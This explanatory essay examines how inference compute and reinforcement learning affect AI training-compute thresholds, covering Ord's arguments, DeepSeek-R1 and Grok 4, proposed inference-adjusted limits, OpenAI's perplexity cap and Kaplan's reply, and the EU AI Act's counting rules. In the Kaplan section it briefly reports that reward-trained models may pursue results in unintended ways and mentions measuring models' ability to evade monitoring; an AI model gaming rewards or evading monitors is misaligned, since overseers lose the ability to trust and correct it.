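Training works best when all the chips are in one place, but a company could spread inference across many smaller data centres. Ord expected this to reduce the need for enormous sites, some of which require their own power plants. Governments would then find it harder to track frontier AI by watching the largest data centres, and export controls and identity checks on cloud customers would be less effective.

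Companies have kept building on a huge scale. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, from May 2026, estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. These figures do not show how much of the compute is in giant sites, so they are not enough to tell whether Ord was right that inference makes such sites less necessary.

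A large share of inference may also stay in giant data centres because companies do it during training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4 at a single data centre in Memphis, and much of that training was reinforcement learning, which involves a great deal of inference. According to Epoch AI, the training used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and the site seems to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time.

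### How a model can learn from its own inference

The simplest way to use inference in training is to generate synthetic data. A developer has a reasoning model use a lot of compute to write proofs or programs, checks the results, and adds the best to the text for pre-training the next model. Ord thinks this could relieve the shortage of good text. He cites court documents which indicate that Meta trained on a pirate library because it could not reach GPT-4's level otherwise. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A developer could also have the model write many drafts of an essay, edit them and keep the best, but essays are harder to judge. Ord sees little new for governance here, because the result is simply more pre-training.

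He worries more about a process called iterated distillation and amplification, which has three steps:

1. Amplification: give a model extra inference compute so that it performs better than usual.
2. Distillation: train a new model to produce equally good results without the extra compute.
3. Repeat the process with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go, learned this way. For each position, its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. For amplification, DeepMind added a search that called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. This stronger player then played 25,000 games against itself. For distillation, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winners of the games. The improved network then guided a better search in the next round. The program started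 with no knowledge of Go strategy and played 29 million games in 40 days, or about 1,160 rounds.

Ord compares the results using Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher has odds of about ten to one:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

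AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and within 72 hours beat it by 100 games to none. Distillation had made its final network strong enough to play at a professional level without looking ahead. Superhuman play still required inference at deployment, where search added another 2,130 Elo points, or odds of roughly 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search.

To apply the same process to language models, a developer would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers immediately, and repeat. Ord calls this a plausible route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI quickly makes itself much more capable. He also notes that the gains might level off after a few rounds, that each round might need a larger model or take too long, and that many useful tasks lack Go's exact criterion for success. By October he had added that no company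 was known to have made the method work for language models, which he considered a reason for doubt.

### Above the threshold and out of sight

Ord argues that inference inside training counts toward training-compute thresholds because it is part of making the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) breaks down the compute used in a common form of reinforcement learning. Each token in the model's attempts takes 10 FLOP per parameter: 2 to generate it, 2 to run a reference copy of the model that keeps the trained version from drifting too far, and 6 to train on the token.

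The hundred-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, just under the European threshold. At 10^12 FLOP per token, a trillion tokens of attempts, or 100 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, would take it over the threshold. So a threshold can still cover a model that gained its ability this way, if the developer counts the compute.

As Ord reads the EU's AI Act, its threshold triggers oversight only when a company puts the model on the European market. A company could use inference to improve a model for months and keep it for its own staff, without having to tell anyone outside how capable it was. Policymakers would then plan around models weaker than the best in existence, and the public would have no chance to get used to the stronger ones before they arrived. Ord recommends that companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they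 plan to improve them. He adds that this delay in oversight may be a reason to regulate companies rather than individual models.

Outsiders have only indirect evidence of how much AI development companies leave undisclosed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. A threshold that counts only a model's final training run would miss most of that increase. OpenAI also previewed a version of o3 that was more capable than the one it released four months later, and outsiders knew this only because OpenAI chose to show it.

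### DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and, unlike OpenAI with o1, explained how it had trained the model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from its pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3-Base and first made an experimental version called R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. A program checked the final answers and whether the model had used the required format, but did not judge the reasoning. Each attempt then received a number called its advantage:

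- advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

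During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and reconsider its work without being taught to. Its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding example conversations and further rounds of training.

The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took very little compute compared with pre-training. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That run used 2,048 H800 chips for 55 days, or 2.7 million chip-hours. The reinforcement learning used 512 H800s for about 278 hours, or 142,000 chip-hours, which is about 5 per cent of the pre-training figure.

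The share is even smaller when measured in FLOP, because chips generating text are idle much of the time while data is moved to them. Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's maximum speed in pre-training, but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. On that assumption, reinforcement learning added 1 to 3 per cent to the FLOP used for V3.

R1 is therefore a good example of Ord's first branch, in which a small amount of extra training lets a model use much more inference effectively at deployment. It performed about as well as o1, and on these figures it took about a third of the compute needed to reach the European threshold. Inference explains only part of this result. According to *LLMs4All*, DeepSeek-V3 was already about as good as GPT-4o, so efficient pre-training had produced a leading model below the threshold before DeepSeek made R1.

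R1 also fits poorly with Ord's prediction about open models. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and use it freely. It also released several smaller models that were much cheaper to run, which it had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. These models still reasoned at length, so this was not the kind of distillation in Ord's second branch, where the new model answers well without the extra inference.

Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4, from July 2025, as on Grok 3. Ord cites a report that this roughly equalled the compute used for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours in all and cost about $490 million, but warns that xAI's public statements are vague.

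"Equal" could refer to chip time or to FLOP. If xAI divided its chip time equally, reinforcement learning would have used about half as many FLOP as pre-training, taking the middle of Epoch's two ranges. The total was far above 10^25 FLOP in either case, since 246 million H100-hours comes to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP even at a tenth of full speed. A European-style threshold would therefore easily cover a model like Grok 4.

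Ord estimated that Grok 4's post-training used about 10^26 FLOP and thought that its performance had not improved much in return. He took this as inconclusive evidence that future gains would come mainly from inference at deployment. About three months later, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reached nearly the opposite view in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They argued that more reinforcement learning was producing major gains and that AI companies were concentrating on scaling it up.

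Both could be partly right, because the two branches are less separate than Ord's essay suggests. Reinforcement learning uses inference inside training, and one of its main effects is to let the model make good use of longer reasoning afterwards. A company that scales up inference in training will therefore often need more of it at deployment, and vice versa.

### How much reinforcement learning can teach

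In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a more general reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can take over from pre-training. In pre-training, the model can learn something from every token. Choosing one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but late in training the model can predict most of the text, so each token offers only about 3 bits of new information.

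In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives one result. If it succeeds with probability p, the information in that result is

- −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The information from one attempt peaks at 1 bit when the chance of success is 50 per cent. At 99 per cent it is 0.08 bits, because success was already expected. Reasoning models like R1 wrote about 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they received at most 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that works through a million tokens receives at most a hundredth of that per token. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning offers between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same computing time.

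Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that developers can raise them by giving partial credit. Information also varies in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skill, as it did in DeepMind's game-playing programs, and that new models will have fewer unexpected abilities outside the subjects that companies train them on.

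*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops the point about useful information into the most persuasive reply. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which would be impossible if the number of bits were what mattered. Most of the information in pre-training is unrelated to the task, while reinforcement learning provides very little information, but all of it concerns success. As evidence, the essay notes that training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts provides far more bits but usually works less well than reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning gives a sparse signal that is easy to separate from the noise.

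The reply accepts part of Ord's argument. Reinforcement learning works only when pre-training has produced a model that sometimes succeeds, so it could not teach a model a language from nothing. Most of the gains are on tasks similar to those used in training.

On either view, total training FLOP is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning has done. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on a hard mathematics exam by 62 points while adding at most a few per cent to its training compute. If a developer used the same method to train a dangerous skill with answers that a computer could check, the total would barely change.

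Ord also estimated how the gains grow with compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates that at that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. An online version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Companies could make big increases at first because they started from almost nothing, but they cannot do so for much longer.

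Epoch AI considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change the result. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved algorithm gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute. But Epoch agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs.

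By February 2026 Ord expected companies to keep scaling pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference together, perhaps in a ratio of 3 to 1 to 2. Tremlett and Ord record his estimate that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the reports about Grok 4, unless xAI was well ahead of other companies or its figure referred to chip time. Ord predicted that progress would slow only a little in 2026 and appreciably in 2027 or later.

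## Proposals to count inference, or to measure something else, in legal limits

If extra inference can partly replace extra training, a legal limit could count both. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the United States and the European Union do this. They wanted to keep training-compute thresholds but correct them for techniques that get more ability out of less training. They estimated that inference allows the largest reduction in training compute, usually about a hundredfold, compared with up to about tenfold for building on an existing model and at most about fourfold for enlarging a trained model.

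### A rule for adding inference to training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos count the inference compute a model uses per request. They compare it with what a "compute-optimal" model would use, meaning one whose size and training data are balanced to get the most from a given amount of training compute. Going 2 to 3 orders of magnitude above that baseline usually saves about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, and after that the gains level off. In mathematics and coding the gains continue for longer, and 5 to 6 orders of magnitude of inference save 3 to 4 of training. The regulator would then credit the model with the training it had saved:

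- adjusted compute = training compute × 10^(orders of magnitude saved)

Take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos put its baseline at about 10^11 FLOP. If the developer lets it use 10^14, that is 3 orders of magnitude more, which saves about 2 in training. The adjusted figure is 10^26, ten times the European threshold. (Their own version of the example goes up to 10^15 and calls the increase 3 orders of magnitude when it is 4. On most tasks the answer is the same, because the gains have levelled off by then.)

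The baseline needs more work before anyone could put it in a law. By the formula given earlier, a model with 50 billion parameters uses 10^11 FLOP, the baseline amount, to process a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP, so the rule, read literally, would multiply the training compute of almost every chatbot by a hundred. A regulator would have to decide how long a normal answer is, and the adjusted figure would depend heavily on that decision.

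The baseline also changes over time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking relative to the compute-optimal size by about 40 per cent a year, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A model at half the optimal size can generate twice as many tokens as an optimal-size model for the same FLOP per request.

### Where the exchange rate came from

The rate goes back to *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published at Epoch AI in July 2023, more than a year before o1. They looked at five techniques for trading between training and inference compute, including training a smaller model for longer, searching ahead as AlphaGo Zero does, and sampling many answers. For the four they studied in most depth, they drew curves through the combinations of training and inference compute that gave equal performance, then measured how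 far along a curve a developer could go before the trade became very inefficient.

AlphaCode, a DeepMind program that wrote large numbers of candidate solutions to programming problems, is one of the clearer examples. It could reach the same performance with 1 order of magnitude less training compute if it used about 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats the general conclusion that each technique can save around 1 order of magnitude of compute. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could save 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, but usually not more, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

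Tasks with answers that are easy to check were the exception. For these, increasing inference compute by 6 orders of magnitude could save 3 orders of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect many economically important tasks to be like this, but they named hacking as a possible example.

So the figures are rules of thumb, drawn from models not trained to reason at length. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure the savings, and that better research could make the estimates more precise.

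Newer evidence gives a similar rate. Using the GPQA Diamond results described earlier, Ruiloba Portilla estimates a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, although the fourteenfold gap in tokens in those results is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. He also found that models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens on a test of reasoning about long documents as models in the next higher band of training compute. He cites an estimate that reasoning models did as well on three science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute.

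These comparisons all cover a gap of about 1 order of magnitude in training compute, so they support the exchange rate over that range but don't show that it holds over 2 or 3 orders of magnitude. The data are also limited. Most companies do not publish their training compute, so Ruiloba Portilla had to rely on outside estimates, and his analysis leaves out repeated sampling, the source of much of the 2023 evidence.

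### Ord's example at the published rate

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord supposed that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if given 10,000 times its usual inference. In this example, increasing inference by 4 orders of magnitude has the same effect as increasing training compute by 3. The table compares this with the results the various rates would give.

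| Rate | Training gained from 10,000 times more inference | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's example | 3 orders of magnitude | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ord's rule of thumb (0.7 per order) | 2.8 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | about 2 | 10^26 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 2 to 3.2 | 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, if the gains never levelled off | 2.9 | 7 × 10^26 |

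The mathematics and coding row assumes that the saving builds up evenly over the 5 or 6 orders of magnitude.

On most tasks, then, Ord's example is about ten times more generous to inference than the published rate, though in mathematics and coding it is near the top of the range. The disagreement is more about how long the rate holds than about the rate. Ord's 0.7 is almost exactly the reciprocal of Ruiloba Portilla's 1.4, but Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period he looked at, and thought this slightly weakened Ord's example. Another Epoch AI article also describes the trade as working only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

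Ord knew about the plateaus, and wrote that a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times more inference. He expected the plateaus to recede, and pointed out that o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. However, those are different models, so the comparison doesn't show what one model can gain from a 10,000-fold increase.

Who is right hardly matters for the European threshold, because in every row of the table the model goes from a tenth of the threshold to at least ten times above it. Using 10,000 times the usual inference is also feasible. For a model that normally writes 1,000 tokens, it means writing 10 million, a fifth of the budget that AISI allowed in hacking tests costing about $10 an attempt.

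### Why regulators would struggle to use the count

Ord did not think adding inference to the threshold would solve the problem. Training-compute thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, in his words "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A count that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model, so the same model could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another.

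Users often decide how much compute a model uses for inference. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have low, medium and high reasoning settings, and anyone who has downloaded them can run them as many times as they like. Pistillo and Villalobos do not specify whether the law should count the average request, the longest one the developer allows or the longest one anybody has made. If it counted the longest one anybody has made, a customer with a large budget could push a model over the threshold long after its release, and the developer would then have duties because of someone else's use.

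Timing is a problem even without such customers. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, as Heim and Koessler stressed, but nobody knows at that stage how much inference people will use. The developer could forecast it, but that would be much harder to check than a count of chips and weeks.

The exchange rate also varies by task, but a law would have to use one number. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models, the larger of which took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. He suspects that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder and longer tasks, but he compared only two reasoning settings per model, which is a fairly weak basis for a general rule.

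Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the problem may turn out smaller than expected, because heavy inference makes every request more expensive and developers may have little reason to substitute it for training. This argument applies to products with millions of users, but not to somebody who needs only a few hard tasks done. They also raise a doubt about enforcement. If inference can save 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute in mathematics and coding, regulators applying a 10^26 FLOP threshold would have to watch models trained with as little as 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP. Hundreds of models were already above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024. A threshold that covers hundreds of models, many of them from universities and small companies, no longer serves the purpose Heim and Koessler intended.

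### A lower line for models trained to reason

Ord suggested a way to keep the thresholds without measuring inference. The law could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if the developer had trained them to benefit from a lot of inference. A regulator could then classify a model by how the developer had trained it. Ord thought this would be more complicated than a single threshold and would leave more borderline cases.

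DeepSeek-R1's pre-training, for example, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold but above Ord's lower one. The burden of lowering the threshold also seemed manageable, at least at first. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10^24. Those numbers will have grown since.

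The hundredfold gap between Ord's two thresholds is probably too wide, since most of the newer evidence suggests that reasoning gives about a tenfold advantage. The bigger problem is that distinguishing reasoning models from others is now much less useful. Few models had been trained to reason at length in early 2025, but leading developers now train models this way routinely, so a lower threshold for reasoning models is close to a lower threshold for everybody.

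The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, handles post-training differently. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote his analysis on a MIRI fellowship, describes its three proposed limits:

- a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP
- declaration, approval and oversight for runs above 10^22
- a ban on post-training runs above 10^23

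A separate limit on post-training does cover the stage where models learn to reason. But the reinforcement learning for R1 used between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, by the figures given earlier, so this limit would not have stopped it. MIRI's rules would have applied to R1 because of its pre-training.

### Testing at a declared budget

A regulator could also leave the threshold alone and change the tests. Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi, of the French research institute Inria, argued for this at the ICML conference in 2026. In *The Inference Gap*, he calls for the inference budget to become something that governments can regulate in its own right, and proposes three requirements:

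- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model.
- They would run tests for dangerous capabilities at that budget.
- In high-risk uses, they would keep logs of the model's full reasoning, which auditors could ask to see.

Auditors could check the declared budget against the service's technical specifications and logs. Piochi thinks the EU could add all of this to its code of practice for general-purpose models as technical annexes, without waiting for a research breakthrough.

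This approach deals with most objections to counting inference. The developer sets the maximum, so one customer's behaviour cannot change the model's legal status. Testers measure directly what the extra inference does on the tasks that matter, so they don't need an exchange rate between training and inference compute. The approach also fits AISI's finding that a model tested with too few tokens can look much weaker than it is.

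The declared maximum covers a single call, though, and Piochi notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls in one job. Tests of single calls, he adds, miss what happens when the agent combines them. His example is a hacking agent, built on a model below the threshold, which scores as safe at a standard budget but becomes more dangerous when it can run code, search the web and keep trying. A limit on each call would do little to prevent this. AISI set its limits for a whole attempt, which seems the better unit.

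His claim that the inference used by agents can far exceed the model's training compute can be true of all users together. But 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each come to 50 million tokens. That equals AISI's budget for one hacking attempt, which was only about a millionth of the compute in the example training run.

Piochi accepts that his requirements work best when the developer runs the model on its own servers. For open-weight models, he can only suggest that developers publish the information alongside the model. Testing at the compute budget sold to customers would also miss what a company's own staff can do with a larger one, as OpenAI did with the o3 preview. Someone still has to decide which developers must run the tests. EU law lets the European Commission designate a model because of its capabilities, but the usual trigger is training compute. Piochi's requirements would make the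 second stage of Heim and Koessler's scheme more reliable, but they would not help identify a dangerous model that never reaches that stage.

### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring something other than compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss that Kaplan and colleagues studied in 2020. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and

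- loss = average of −ln(probability)
- perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better for both.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity, which is the same as loss, falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The milestone for crossing a limit might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman,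 made the wider case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Heim and Koessler describe a chain from compute to loss to capabilities to risk. Measuring perplexity skips the first step, which more efficient training makes less reliable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a report in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit on loss would apply however little compute a company had used to reach that loss. Developers can also measure loss as soon as pre-training ends, before anyone has used the model.

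But reasoning models weakened the next step, from loss to capabilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, on OpenAI's own chart, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, therefore came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

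### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The main one is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same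 loss, so a perplexity limit would treat them alike despite the 22-point difference in their capability scores.

Lorica credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. These scores cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the longer reasoning it makes possible, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from inference at deployment. A limit based on perplexity would not capture gains from either source.

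Kaplan also warned that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He considers reinforcement learning the riskier way to make models more capable, because a model rewarded for results may learn to pursue them in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

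Manheim raised the more technical problem that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,400 has a loss of 0.50. A regulator could probably fix this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could easily build a shared set of texts for comparing companies.

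The pull towards reinforcement learning is harder to deal with. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit would leave untouched. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued if loss had stayed constant.

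On that evidence, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Under a real cap, companies would also move people and chips into post-training, which would probably reduce the slowdown.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, arguing that a partial slowdown is better than none and that companies could add further limits once they had agreed on one. But they note that Pachocki himself listed the neglect of progress outside pre-training as a weakness of his proposal, and they think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods and use them all at once when the cap was lifted. Kaplan's objections are mostly reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had also asked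 for "other measurements", so the two companies may not disagree much.

Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capability would capture gains from reinforcement learning that loss does not reflect. It would also bring back the problem of the inference budget, because a reasoning model's score depends on how many tokens the testers let it use.

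## The EU AI Act and what it counts as training compute

The European Union's training-compute threshold is already in force, unlike perplexity, which OpenAI and Anthropic can still argue about because no law uses it. How well the threshold accounts for inference compute depends on the AI Act's wording and on what the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, tells developers to count.

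### Capability, presumption and designation

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and training compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of people and businesses using it. Inference compute is not on the list, but benchmark results and autonomy depend on it. In its question-and-answer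 document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission accepted that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep working on a task).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it interprets these rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks for as long as it exists, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total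 training compute before pre-training starts.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. This argument should get easier to make for any given model over time, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. The developer cannot support this argument with safety measures, since they do not change what the model can do.

In principle, the same definition covers a model that reaches the frontier with less compute. DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 with compute well below the threshold, would have been an obvious candidate when it came out. But under the guidelines, only two things trigger notification, and both are amounts of compute, so the Commission has to identify a model like R1 without being notified.

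### What developers have to count

The general rule in the guidelines is that developers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission takes this rule from a recital, or explanatory passage, in the Act. The recital refers to work done to improve a model "prior to deployment" and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

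A developer that trains a model on synthetic data it keeps private must count the compute used to generate that data, including the data it throws away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

The guidelines don't name reinforcement learning, but these rules clearly cover most of it. Each token in the model's attempts takes 10 FLOP per parameter. Six are used to train on the token, which changes the parameters directly, and two are used to generate it, which produces private training data. The other two run a reference copy of the model and probably count too, because the copy affects what the model learns. Attempts from which the model learns nothing, as when all 16 of R1-Zero's answers to a question were right, should count for the same reason as discarded samples.

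Developers can leave out several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- training a separate reward model, which scores another model's attempts
- training a "parent" model whose outputs a new model learns from

The last exclusion matters most for inference used in training. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter parent model generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a new 10-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10^22. The new model's total is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of the threshold, even if the parent took 10^26 FLOP to train.

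This creates a gap in the case that worried Ord, repeated rounds of amplification and distillation. Compute adds up across rounds if the developer keeps training the same parameters, but if it starts a new model each time, the count restarts and includes only the compute used to train that model and generate its data. A small model may not be able to acquire all the capabilities of the model it was distilled from, but much of the compute behind those it did acquire would go uncounted.

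Inference at deployment does not count, because it comes after the work the recital describes and leaves the parameters unchanged. But if a developer trains a model on answers it has already given to users, those answers resemble private synthetic data, and it is unclear from the guidelines whether the compute that produced them then counts.

### A model just under the threshold

The hundred-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, so its developer can add another 10^24 before it reaches the threshold. The table shows the effect of various ways the developer could use more compute, each considered separately.

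| Extra compute | FLOP used | FLOP counted | New official total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on 2 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 (over) |
| Writing 6 trillion tokens of proofs, keeping them private and training on the best tenth | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 (over) |
| The same, but publishing all the proofs | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
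| Training a separate reward model | 2 × 10^24 | 0 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Safety tests with 10,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each | 10^23 | 0 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Giving users 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each | 9 × 10^24 | 0 | 9 × 10^24 |

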